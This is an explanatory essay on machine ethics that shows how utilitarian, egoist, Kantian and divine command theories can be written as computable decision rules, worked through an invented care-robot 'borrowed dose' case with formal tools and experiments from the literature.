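# Kantian, utilitarian, divine command and egoist ethics as computable decision rules for machines

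## What must a moral theory supply before a machine can apply it?

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In the top-down approach, they write a moral theory out as a procedure a program can run, whereas in the bottom-up approach the machine learns from examples. Act utilitarianism, ethical egoism, Kant's ethics and divine command theory are four classic candidates for the top-down approach. Philosophers developed all four for human readers, who fill in much of what the theories leave unstated without noticing.

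Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, for machines we need algorithms." The paper mentions a joke puzzle, Cake or Death, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. The answer is obvious to any philosopher, but a program of this kind has only the background knowledge that somebody put into it. The same limit applies to questions about promises, loans and lies. The program also needs a decision rule, which is a procedure that takes the available actions and facts about them and returns the set of permitted actions. None of the four theories is a decision rule as it stands.

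### Four theories of right action

Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if it produces more net good than anything else the agent could do on that occasion. Net good is the total good for everyone minus the total bad, and the classic utilitarians (Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick) took pleasure to be the only good and pain the only bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry divides the theory into eleven claims, most pairs of them logically independent, and a programmer has to settle every one. They include the claims that only consequences matter, that their values are added up, that the total counts rather than the average, and that equal benefits to different people weigh the same. Bentham did not offer the theory as a procedure, and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, cites his remark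 that nobody should expect to run the full calculation before each moral judgment. Bench-Capon concludes that the principle is a criterion for judging actions.

Ethical egoism is the view that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, doing it maximises their own self-interest. Psychological egoism is the descriptive claim that each of us has one ultimate aim, our own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) entry gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. This is a problem for psychological egoism, since he does not seem to be pursuing his own welfare. It is not a counterexample to ethical egoism, because an ethical egoist can reply that if the act really was bad for him, he ought not to have done it. Only ethical egoism could become a decision rule for a machine, because psychological egoism describes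 human motives without prescribing any action.

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that a single supreme principle, the categorical imperative, binds all rational agents whatever they want. He stated it in several formulas, two of which have mattered most to programmers. The universal law test applies to a maxim, which is the principle an agent acts on, stated as circumstances, act and purpose. An agent may act only on a maxim that the agent could at the same time will everyone to act on. The humanity formula forbids treating a person merely as a means, but it allows some uses of a person as a means. *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a passenger who uses a taxi driver as a means of transport. The passenger does nothing wrong so long as he or she behaves in a way the driver could consent to, for instance by paying the agreed price.

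Divine command theory holds that moral obligation consists in obedience to God's commands. The content of those commands varies with the religion and the theorist, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*. The metaethical version of the theory explains what obligation is, but the normative version is the useful one for a program. It has one basic obligation, to obey God, and every other obligation follows from what God has commanded. Even an atheist can accept this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) compares it to an army that has no lieutenants because of a glitch in promotions, where it would still be true that privates ought to obey lieutenants. A program doesn't need theology to run such a rule either, but someone has to write it a finite list of commands.

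### The borrowed dose

A reader can check any of the four theories by hand using a small invented case. A care robot acts on behalf of Ada, who is called its principal. Ada borrowed a dose of medicine from Ben and promised to return it today. Cleo is ill. The robot has the dose and can do one of three things.

| Action | Who ends up with the dose | What the robot tells Ben | Utility for Ada | Utility for Ben | Utility for Cleo |
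|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Ben | Nothing to explain | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Keep | Ada | That the dose was lost, which is false | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Give | Cleo | The truth | 1 | 0 | 9 |

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one individual. The numbers here are stipulated, and higher is better. All three people's numbers use the same scale, so one point for Ben equals one point for Cleo. Whether anyone could measure utility this way is an old and fair worry. The robot knows for certain how each action will turn out, and the outcome affects nobody else. To keep the arithmetic short, the case leaves out the sensible option of ringing Ben to ask for another day.

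For divine command theory, the case supplies a default code of two commands, do not lie and do not steal, and specifies that withholding a loan counts as theft. This clarification matters as much as the commands, because without it a program could not tell whether "theft" covers a dose that its owner handed over willingly.

### Four parts of a computable rule

Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, has a compact way of writing down what all such programs have in common. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, defines an ethical reasoner as a function:

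$$ER : (\mathcal{L} \times EE \times \mathcal{A}) \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{A})$$

The decision rule takes a description of the situation in some logical language $\mathcal{L}$, an ethical encoding $EE$ (a set of rules or utilities), and the set of available actions $\mathcal{A}$. It returns a subset of $\mathcal{A}$, which is a member of the power set $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{A})$. The borrowed dose example has three actions and so eight possible outputs, from all three actions to none. Actions outside the returned set are forbidden, actions inside it are permitted, and if the set has only one member, that action is required. The definition allows the set to be empty, in which case the rule forbids every action available to the robot.

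Dennis separates the encoding from the mechanism that turns it into a decision. In theory, the people affected can approve the encoding, and engineers can then check that the mechanism works as it should. But people may approve numbers that each look harmless without seeing what decisions they will lead to. One of Dennis's examples is a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. Its encoding assigns −1 to people leaving the house and 10 to people being safe. Its mechanism is the principle of double effect, which requires that the good consequences of an action outweigh the bad and that the agent not intend any bad consequence. In a daytime fire, evacuating scores −1 + 10 = 9 and staying scores 0, so a program that simply picked the highest total would evacuate everyone. Double effect blocks the evacuation, probably because leaving is how people become safe. Whoever intends an end normally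 intends the means to it, so the smart home would be intending something its encoding counts as bad.

It helps to cut a little finer than encoding and mechanism. Any computable version of the four theories needs:

1. a description of the actions and their outcomes, including whatever the theory treats as relevant (a promise, a lie, a purpose);
2. a list of who counts, that is, of the moral patients, the beings whose interests or treatment the rule takes into account;
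3. an evaluation, which attaches a number, a pass or fail, or a ranking to each action;
4. a selection step, which turns the evaluations into a set of permitted actions.

A breakdown like this has some theoretical support. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that two parameters are enough to represent any moral theory in a very large class: which properties of the options matter in a given context, and how they matter. The description and the list of who counts roughly correspond to the first parameter, and the evaluation and the selection step to the second.

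The selection step is mostly a formality, but it can fail for trivial reasons. Under the definition of act utilitarianism above, the right act produces *more* net good than any alternative. If two acts tie for best, neither meets this definition, and a program that followed it literally would permit neither. The obvious fix, which a human reader makes without thinking, is to permit every act that no alternative beats.

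The theories depend on the four parts to different degrees. Utilitarianism depends most on the evaluation. Everyone is on the list and selection means finding the largest total, but it is difficult to give each person a number that can sensibly be added to the others. Egoism can use the same arithmetic with only one person on the list, so the result depends almost entirely on who that person is, which is far from obvious when a robot acts for somebody else. Kant's ethics depends mainly on the description. "Keep the dose" has no maxim until somebody adds the circumstances and the purpose, and two honest people might add different ones. Divine command theory also depends mainly on the evaluation, but the program looks each action up in the code instead of calculating a value. It would be the easiest of the four to program if actions were already labeled, for example as "theft".

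In one system that Charisi and colleagues describe, a software agent has a ranking of abstract principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and picks the action that violates the ranking least. But much of the moral judgement is made outside the agent, which has to be told which action violates which principle.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Not every machine that behaves well does so by applying a theory. The philosopher James Moor drew the distinction that the field still uses. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers have built ethical considerations into the way it works, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks the customer's funds and pays out the right amount; an aircraft has a device that warns the pilot of the ground. Neither of them represents a moral question anywhere. An explicit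 ethical agent, by contrast, processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, if need be by resolving a conflict between principles. (Moor's other two kinds mark the ends of the scale. Ethical impact agents merely have effects that matter morally, as even a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Full ethical agents have consciousness, intentionality and free will, like normal adult humans.)

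A medicine cabinet that opened only for the owner of each dose would be an implicit ethical agent. It would return Ben's medicine to him even if Cleo were dying. A robot that runs one of the four theories on the table above is an explicit ethical agent, or a modest attempt at one.

Moor thinks of explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. This is close to Kant's view that an action has moral worth only if it comes from duty. Bench-Capon attributes less to the machine. On his account, the designer chooses a utility function or a set of rules, and the machine maximises the function or follows the rules. It does not discover the rules or follow them for the sake of the moral law. Bench-Capon's account is enough for working out which actions a rule permits, since the answer is the same whether or not the machine acts from ethics. It is less clearly enough for Kant,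 whose theory is partly about the agent's own reasons.

Moor also takes up the objection that a machine could never do ethics because ethics has no algorithm. He is willing to grant the premise, but replies that people have no such algorithm either, and that a robot could have a procedure equivalent to whatever people use to reach good decisions. Computers often produce acceptable answers in areas where no algorithm finds the best one. This is a good defense of robots, but it is less help to someone who wants to program a particular theory, because a procedure that usually gives acceptable answers may not implement that theory.

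### Deontic logic and Markov decision processes

Two formal tools turn up again and again in this work. Deontic logic is a formal logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) entry starts from one operator, $OB$, read "it is obligatory that", and defines the others from it:

$$PE\,p = \neg OB\,\neg p \qquad\qquad IM\,p = OB\,\neg p$$

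So $p$ is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory, and impermissible if its opposite is obligatory. Let $r$ stand for "the dose goes back to Ben today". If a designer writes $OB\,r$, the program can derive without further help that it is impermissible for the dose not to go back to Ben today.

The benchmark system, Standard Deontic Logic, also has an axiom that obligations never conflict: $\neg(OB\,p \wedge OB\,\neg p)$. In this logic, some of the ways the world might go are acceptable, and something is obligatory if it holds in all of those acceptable worlds. The system assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world. If $p$ and its negation were both obligatory, both would have to hold in that world, which is impossible. Logicians dispute this assumption. If a designer encodes two conflicting commands in this logic, the result is a contradiction, which gives the machine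 no guidance on what to do.

The Markov decision process (MDP) comes from the other side of the subject, where engineers deal with chance and with sequences of choices. It is a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the version that Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use, $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s)$ is the reward for entering state $s$. A policy $\pi$ picks one action for every state. Its value from state $s$ is the reward the machine can expect over time if it sticks to that policy:

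$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

The borrowed dose is a small MDP with one starting state and three actions, each of which leads with probability 1 to its own end state. The table gives three utilities for each outcome, one per person, but it does not give $R$, the single number that the machine maximises. Somebody has to decide how to derive that reward from the utilities. Ada made her promise before the robot had anything to choose, so the promise can make a difference only if the designer records it in the state. The same holds for Ben's false belief that the dose is lost.

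### Ethics as the goal or as a constraint

A moral theory can enter such a model in two places. It can supply the goal, so that the reward measures how morally the machine acts. Or the machine can keep an ordinary goal, such as getting Ada through her day, while the theory supplies a moral constraint, a condition that the machine's plan must meet.

Designers who take the goal route usually also have a task for the machine, and must combine it with the ethical goal. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes one method. The designer defines separate rewards for the task and for ethics, then adds them using weights that guarantee the best policy under the combined reward is also ethically optimal. Among the weights that achieve this, the designer chooses those that interfere least with the machine's learning. Suppose a delivery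 robot gains 5 points by taking a shortcut that loses one unit on the ethical scale, and gains nothing by going the long way round. With an ethical weight of 4, the shortcut scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the robot takes it. With a weight of 6, the shortcut scores −1, so the robot goes the long way. The guarantee also requires the robot to learn a policy close enough to the optimal one.

On the constraint route there are no weights to find. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, propose systems that optimise their task while following an ethical framework, and Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, give the general form:

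$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

Here $\rho$ is a moral principle that classifies policies as moral or immoral, and the machine chooses the moral policy that performs best on its task. Any resulting loss in task performance is called the price of morality. If no available policy is moral under the principle, the principle is unrealizable.

Makarova and Abbas argue for this separation with a care robot much like Ada's. Its mission is to remind someone to take their medication, help them in and out of the shower and make a simple breakfast, all fairly quickly. But on most days breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over their coffee. A reward for speed is simple to write, but they think one that balances all those obligations and permissions is easy to get wrong. They add that some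 common goals are known not to fit into a single reward number. So they leave the mission in the reward and write the norms in deontic logic.

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) ask whether constraints on a machine's behavior should be hard, never to be violated, or soft, so that other goals can stretch them. They also expect that a machine built with such constraints would behave inoffensively only in situations that fit the constraints its designers predicted, which they call "bounded morality".

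A moral theory does not determine whether a designer must program it as a goal or as a constraint. Most people would start with utilitarianism and egoism as goals and Kant and divine commands as constraints, which is reasonable. But a designer can turn a command into a goal by attaching a large enough penalty to disobedience. A designer can also base a constraint on maximising value. Makarova and Abbas write their constraints in a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism, in which an agent's duty is whatever holds when the agent acts to maximise expected value. The mission and the duty are then based on separate values. Ada's robot could be built the same way, with Ada's column of the table as its mission and a sum over all three columns as its constraint.

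## How is utilitarianism turned into a rule, and where do its numbers come from?

Once somebody has supplied the numbers, act utilitarianism fits on one line. The machine takes each available action, multiplies every patient's utility in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and chooses an action with the largest sum:

$$\text{permitted actions} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a)\, u_i(o)$$

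$P$ is the set of moral patients, and $u_i(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$ for patient $i$. The arg max is the set of all actions that reach the highest value. In the borrowed-dose example, each action has one certain outcome, so the robot only has to add up each row of the table. Returning the dose scores 4, keeping it scores 6, and giving it to Cleo scores 1 + 9 = 10. So the robot must give Ben's medicine to Cleo. Ada's promise and the lie that goes with keeping the dose affect the calculation only through any effect they have on the three people's utilities.

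Classic utilitarianism attaches no probabilities to outcomes, according to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), though expected utility fits into it well. Adding probabilities can change whether an unlucky choice counts as wrong. Suppose the medicine helps 99 patients in 100, but not Cleo. If rightness depends on what actually happens, the robot did wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) uses what the agent can rationally believe about the consequences, so a choice based on a reasonable belief is not wrong just because the belief was false. A machine has to rely on such beliefs, because the actual consequences have not happened yet when it chooses.

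A utilitarian rule can do without probabilities. *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, builds on a deontic logic by the philosopher John Horty, in which every possible world has a social utility and each choice leaves several worlds open. One choice beats another if every world it might lead to is at least as good as every world the other might lead to, and at least one is strictly better. The agent ought to bring about whatever holds under all the unbeaten choices. In their example, one choice leads to a world worth 0 or 2 and the other to a world worth 0 or −1, so the first is better whatever the odds. If the other choice led to a world worth 1 or −1 instead, neither would beat the other and the logic would permit both. Most real choices overlap like this, which is a good reason to use probabilities.

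### Jeremy

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote one of the first utilitarian programs in 2004 and called it Jeremy, after Bentham. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, in which utility is pleasure minus displeasure. The user enters the available actions and the people whom each action affects. For every person and action, the user then estimates three things: how intense the pleasure or displeasure will be (for example, on a scale from −2 to 2), how long it will last (for example, in days), and how likely it is. Jeremy multiplies the three, adds up the products for everyone, and returns the action with the highest total:

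$$\text{net pleasure}(a) = \sum_{i} \text{intensity}_i \times \text{duration}_i \times \text{probability}_i$$

A user could produce the borrowed dose table from the following estimates, with every probability set to 1. If the robot returns the dose, Ben gets intensity 2 for two days, for a total of 4. If Ada keeps it, she gets intensity 2 for three days, for a total of 6. If Cleo gets it, Ada gets intensity 1 for one day and Cleo gets intensity 2 for four and a half days, for a total of 10. Jeremy's answer is therefore to give Cleo the dose. If the medicine has only an even chance of helping Cleo, her part falls from 9 to 4.5 and the total falls to 5.5, so Jeremy's answer changes to keeping the dose.

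Bentham's list of criteria was longer than Jeremy's. In *Utilitarianism*, McCracken gives it as intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon the pleasure comes), fecundity (whether more pleasure is likely to follow) and purity (whether pain is likely to follow). Jeremy has no separate entry for the last three. A careful user can include later pleasures and pains in the estimates, which roughly accounts for fecundity and purity. As for propinquity, many utilitarians deny that a pleasure is worth less because it comes later.

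The bigger gap is in the entries that Jeremy does have. Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus* identifies quantifying pleasure as the major problem with such a calculus, and Jeremy leaves that to the user. A machine adds correctly and has no relatives to favour, but its impartiality does little good if the user is partial. A user who would like to keep the dose only has to lower Cleo's intensity from 2 to 1. Cloos's *The Utilibot Project* proposed a household robot that would choose its own actions to maximise human well-being. Such a robot has to estimate the numbers itself, which removes the biased user but makes the measurement problem harder.

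Jeremy's developers admit that its method may not always agree with obvious moral intuition, according to Rautenbach and Keet (2020) in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give two objections. Act utilitarianism can justify violating one person's rights for a greater net good. It can also conflict with justice, because what people deserve depends on how they behaved in the past, and the theory only adds up future consequences. Ada's promise to Ben is also in the past, so the theory doesn't count the promise itself.

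These objections led them to a second program, W.D., which *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes as following several duties instead of a single absolute one. The idea came from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. This approach requires someone to specify which duty takes priority in a conflict, and Ross offered only intuition for deciding that.

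*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) criticises Jeremy for relying only on a theory that ignores context, virtues and limits on individual harm. The complaint about context seems wrong, or at least badly put, because act utilitarianism permits a lie in one situation and forbids it in another, depending on the consequences. The complaint about individual harm is correct, since Jeremy's formula does not limit how much one person can lose.

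### Act utilitarianism as a constraint on driving

Jeremy makes the total the goal. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein make it a moral constraint, which permits only actions whose total for other people is high enough. To calculate that total, Nashed and colleagues give the machine a model of each member $i$ of the moral community, which is their term for the set of moral patients. The model has three parts:

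- a value function $V_i(s_i)$, which measures how well $i$ can expect to do from situation $s_i$;
- a correspondence function $p_i(s, s_i)$, the probability that $i$ is in situation $s_i$ when the machine is in state $s$;
- an impact function $f_i(s, s', s_i, s_i')$, the probability that the machine's move from $s$ to $s'$ will cause $i$ to move from $s_i$ to $s_i'$.

The expected value for $i$ if the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$ is then

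$$\check{V}_i^a(s) = \sum_{s_i} p_i(s, s_i) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{s_i'} f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')\, V_i(s_i')$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each member $i$, the machine takes the value of every situation $i$ might end up in and weights it by the chance that the machine's move puts $i$ there. It then averages over where the action might take the machine and where $i$ might be now, and adds up the results for all members. The constraint permits an action if its sum is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best available sum, and a policy is moral if it chooses a permitted action in every state.

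The tolerance $\tau$ is the amount of total welfare that the designer lets the machine give up for its task. Suppose the care robot's task is to do well for Ada, and the constraint covers all three people in the borrowed-dose example. With $\tau = 0$, only giving is permissible. Ada gets 1 when she could have had 6, so the price of morality is 5. With $\tau = 5$, keeping the dose is also permissible, because its total of 6 is within 5 of the maximum. The robot then keeps the dose, and the price of morality is 0.

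Nashed and colleagues tested the constraint on simulated roadworks where two lanes merge into one. A car with the right of way can either continue or let in a car from the other lane. Every car loses one point for each time step spent waiting to reach the single lane. The results come from a small version with two positions in each lane. Without a moral constraint, the car with the right of way never gives way. The researchers also replaced the correspondence functions, the impact functions or both with guesses that treat every possibility as equally likely.

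| What the car has to go on | Always gives way | Mixed, depending on the state | Never gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative models of other cars | $\tau$ below 1.80 | $\tau$ from 1.80 to 3.80 | $\tau$ of 3.80 or more |
| Uniform guess about where they are | no $\tau$ | $\tau$ below 23.43 | $\tau$ of 23.43 or more |
| Uniform guess about its effect on them | no $\tau$ | no $\tau$ | every $\tau$ |
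| Both guesses | no $\tau$ | no $\tau$ | every $\tau$ |

Since the points are time steps, a tolerance of 1.80 means roughly that the car may delay the other drivers by a combined 1.8 steps. The moral community in this experiment includes only the other vehicles nearby, so the sum leaves out the car's own delay. With a tolerance of zero, the car would delay its own occupants by an hour to save another driver a second. This is altruism, whereas an act utilitarian would also count the car's own occupants.

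The bottom half of the table is more worrying. If the car assigns equal probability to every effect it might have on others, then continuing and giving way have the same expected total. All actions tie for best, so the constraint permits all of them, and the car does whatever suits its task, exactly as a machine with no ethics would. Having no idea of its effects on other people does not make a utilitarian machine more cautious.

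The constraint is always realizable, because in any state some action has the highest total. Nashed and colleagues see this as both an advantage and a drawback, since the best available action may still be terrible. Nothing limits the price of morality, which they measure as the largest loss in any state, so the resulting policy may be unfit to deploy. The tolerance is also not easy to adjust. They found that raising it sometimes changed the policy without changing the price of morality, and they say that predicting exactly which policy will result remains difficult.

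### Doubling Ada's scale

All the cars lose points at the same rate, so nobody has to ask whether one driver's point is worth as much as another's. In the borrowed dose, the equivalence is only a stipulation. Suppose someone measures Ada on a scale with units half the size, so that all of her numbers double:

| Action | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Keep | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
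| Give | 2 | 0 | 9 | 11 |

Keeping now wins, although nothing about Ada has changed. The usual way to measure a person's utilities is to look at which gambles they would accept. On the original scale, giving is worth 1 to Ada, returning 0 and keeping 6, so she is indifferent between giving for certain and a gamble with a one-in-six chance of keeping the dose and otherwise returning it. On the doubled scale the numbers are 2, 0 and 12, and she is still indifferent between giving and that gamble. Choices between gambles leave the zero and the unit of a utility scale arbitrary, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. No observation of Ada alone could establish which of the two tables is right. A utilitarian rule therefore needs an interpersonal comparison of utility, which is a judgement about how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

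The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to help. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* explains its assumptions in plain words. There is a definite set of people who matter, and it makes sense to talk about which states of the world are better for each of them. Expected utility is the right way to model "better", both for each person and overall. And if one state is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, it is better overall. The conclusion is that the overall value must be some weighted sum of the individual utilities:

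$$W = \sum_i w_i\, u_i$$

If two states are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on individual utilities. By expected utility, a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes has a value for each person halfway between that person's values for the outcomes, and an overall value halfway between the outcomes' overall values. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. A function of the individual utilities that always preserves these averages must be linear, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect any choice.

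The theorem gives a reason for a machine to add utilities rather than multiply them or take the lowest, but it does not fix the weights. With equal weights, the original table favours giving and the doubled table favours keeping. If Ada's weight in the doubled table is ½, giving is favoured again. All of these are weighted sums, so the theorem is compatible with each of them. Choosing the weights is the same problem as comparing utilities between people. The theorem also takes the set of people who matter as given, but a designer has to choose it.

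Its most disputed assumption is probably that expected utility should govern the overall judgement. Suppose Cleo has an equally ill neighbour and there is only one dose. Giving it to Cleo has the same expected total as tossing a coin between the two, so the rule ranks these options equally. Many people think the coin toss is fairer and therefore better. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection against Harsanyi in 1967. A defender of the theorem can answer that fairness matters because people care about it, so it belongs in their utilities and the two options were not equal.

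### Normalisation

Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that different members' value functions may not have comparable scales. They suggest normalising the functions and making the tolerance a proportion between 0 and 1. One simple way to normalise is to give each person 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. In the borrowed dose, Ada's numbers for returning, keeping and giving become 0, 1 and 1/6. Ben's become 1, 0 and 0, and Cleo's 0, 0 and 1. The totals are 1, 1 and about 1.17, so giving has the highest total, and doubling Ada's scale beforehand doesn't change the result.

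Normalisation treats everybody as having the same amount at stake, and a utilitarian has good reason to object to that. Suppose Cleo has only a headache and the dose is worth 0.9 to her instead of 9. The plain totals are then 4, 6 and 1.9, so the robot should keep the dose. The normalised totals do not change, because Cleo's best outcome still counts as 1.

It also makes the answer depend on options that nobody would choose. If the robot has a fourth action that leaves Ada and Ben with 0 and Cleo with −91, the plain sum ranks it last and keeps the other actions in the same order. But the new action stretches Cleo's range to 100 points, so missing the dose now gives her 0.91 instead of 0. The totals for returning and keeping both rise to 1.91, while giving stays at 1.17. The robot no longer gives Cleo the dose, only because an action that would harm her far more is available. A designer can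 reduce this problem by fixing each person's best and worst outcomes once for all situations, but then has to decide how bad the worst outcome is.

People do make rough comparisons between one person's welfare and another's. Emergency department staff, for example, judge one patient's broken leg to be worse than another's splinter. A designer who has only rough comparisons can check how large an error would change the decision. If $k$ is the factor by which the table understates Ada's utilities, giving scores $9 + k$ and keeping scores $6k$, so giving wins as long as $k$ is below 1.8. The designer doesn't need to know Ada's exact scale, only to be reasonably confident that $k$ is below that threshold.

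### Measuring welfare

The numbers must also measure something, and in the lane-merging experiment they measure waiting time. Nashed and colleagues assume that the other drivers share the car's goal and that all the vehicles have the same model. Waiting time is a convenient measure because a car can estimate delays but not happiness. But a minute's delay for an ambulance then counts the same as a minute's delay for someone going to the shops. The framework allows a designer who anticipates this problem to give the ambulance its own value function.

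In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld argues that machines should maximise the satisfaction of preferences. He thinks pleasure can't be defined for arbitrary agents without falling back on preferences. He also notes that objections to utilitarian machines often take the form "the machine would do X, and nobody wants that", but a machine that satisfies preferences won't do X if nobody wants it. This reply works if literally nobody wants X, but it is less reassuring when most people want X and the person it would be done to doesn't.

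Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) tries to define an object's preferences using Bayesian inference. Even with a definition, some questions remain open. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* lists which entities count as agents, how to weigh them, and how to assess the relative strength of their preferences. (A list of needs such as Abraham Maslow's is another possible stand-in for welfare.)

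The choice of what to count can change the verdict. If only pleasure counts, the lie that the dose was lost does Ben no harm unless he finds out. If Ben's preference for hearing the truth also counts, and is worth 3, the value of keeping the dose falls from 6 to 3, which is less than the value of returning it.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, provide a more dramatic example. They keep the theory of what is good separate from the theory of what is right, so that they can change one and leave the other alone. Their act utilitarian rule forbids an action if some other action has a greater total weight. A doctor must choose between three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients:

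| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed | Score by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The same line of code for the act utilitarian rule permits different treatments depending on how the good is defined. If the good is being helpful, a cure counts for a treatment and a death counts against it, so the rule permits only Gamma, under which 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. If the good is respect for the right to life, any outcome that involves people and does not violate that right counts as good. Patients whose condition is unchanged then count in a treatment's favour, and the rule permits only Alpha, which kills the fewest.

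### Time limits and moral patients

Consequences go on indefinitely, but a program has to stop counting them at some point. Keeping the dose scores 6 today. If Ben finds out next week and refuses to lend Ada anything again, she loses 3 and the total falls to 3. A utilitarian would say that promises matter through effects like this, but a program that stops counting tonight leaves them out. The discount factor in a Markov decision process has a similar effect. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a consequence 44 steps away counts for about 1% of its full size.

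Some consequences can't be forecast. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who was an ancestor of Hitler. A common reply is that the doctor had no more reason to expect a descendant who would do great harm than one who would do great good, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. This reply is plausible when there is no evidence either way, but much less convincing when there is evidence on both sides. For example, if care robots regularly passed borrowed medicine on to whoever needed it most, people might become more generous or they might stop lending medicine, and it isn't obvious which.

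Developers must also decide whom to include in the list of patients. Nashed and colleagues mention cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers and emergency vehicles as plausible members of the moral community on a road, but for simplicity they include only other motorists. They think that having to write the list makes developers less likely to forget someone.

Membership can also be a matter of degree. Oesterheld argues for a continuous scale of moral standing, because any threshold would give two nearly identical creatures very different value. The designer must then find a weight for every creature. Suppose Cleo is Ada's dog, and the robot multiplies Cleo's utility by a weight $w$. Giving then has a score of $1 + 9w$, which beats keeping only if $w$ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Berreby and colleagues also let the designer weight groups of people, such as children above adults. This is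 useful for modelling other people's views, but it abandons the classic principle that equal benefits to different people count equally.

### Indifference to distribution

A sum doesn't show who gets what. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) illustrates this problem in Jeremy with a person whom everyone else humiliates for their own pleasure. If 20 spectators each get one day of mild pleasure, at intensity 1, and the victim suffers at intensity −2 for five days, the total is 20 − 10 = 10, so Jeremy would rank this above leaving the victim alone. Real humiliation probably does more damage than five bad days, but with enough spectators the total would still be positive.

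Another reply is to change the formula. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* mentions maximising the minimum utility, in the manner of the philosopher John Rawls. In the borrowed dose example, every action leaves somebody with 0, so all three tie. The lexicographic version breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, and so on upwards. Giving leaves that person with 1 and the other two actions leave them with 0, so giving wins, and it would still win if Ada's scale were doubled. But the method still requires comparing utilities between people, because the program has to know who is worst off. Moving the zero on Ada's scale could change who that is, although it would not change which action has the highest total, because every total would shift by the same amount.

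Designers can also keep the sum but limit how much any individual may lose. Nashed and colleagues have a separate constraint, based on the Golden Rule, that forbids any action expected to lower any member's value by more than $\tau$. If $\tau$ is small enough, the constraint would protect the humiliated person no matter how many spectators there were.

### Rule utilitarianism

Another response to the hard cases is to apply the sum to rules instead of individual acts. A rule utilitarian asks which rules would have the best consequences if people generally followed them, then judges each act by those rules. If "return what you borrow" is one of them, the robot returns Ben's dose even though giving it to Cleo would do more good today.

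Philosophers have long worried that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent. Oesterheld presents the problem as a dilemma. If we choose the rule with the best consequences, it will be "do the act with the best consequences", which is act utilitarianism. If we restrict the choice, for example to rules that are easy to compute, the machine will sometimes follow a rule when it knows that breaking it would be better. He adds that we don't need rule utilitarianism to save effort, since an act utilitarian machine that cannot forecast everything will adopt rules of thumb anyway. A rule utilitarian could accept the restriction and say that predictability is worth the occasional loss. That seems reasonable for machines in particular, since people who lend things to Ada would like to know in advance what her robot will do.

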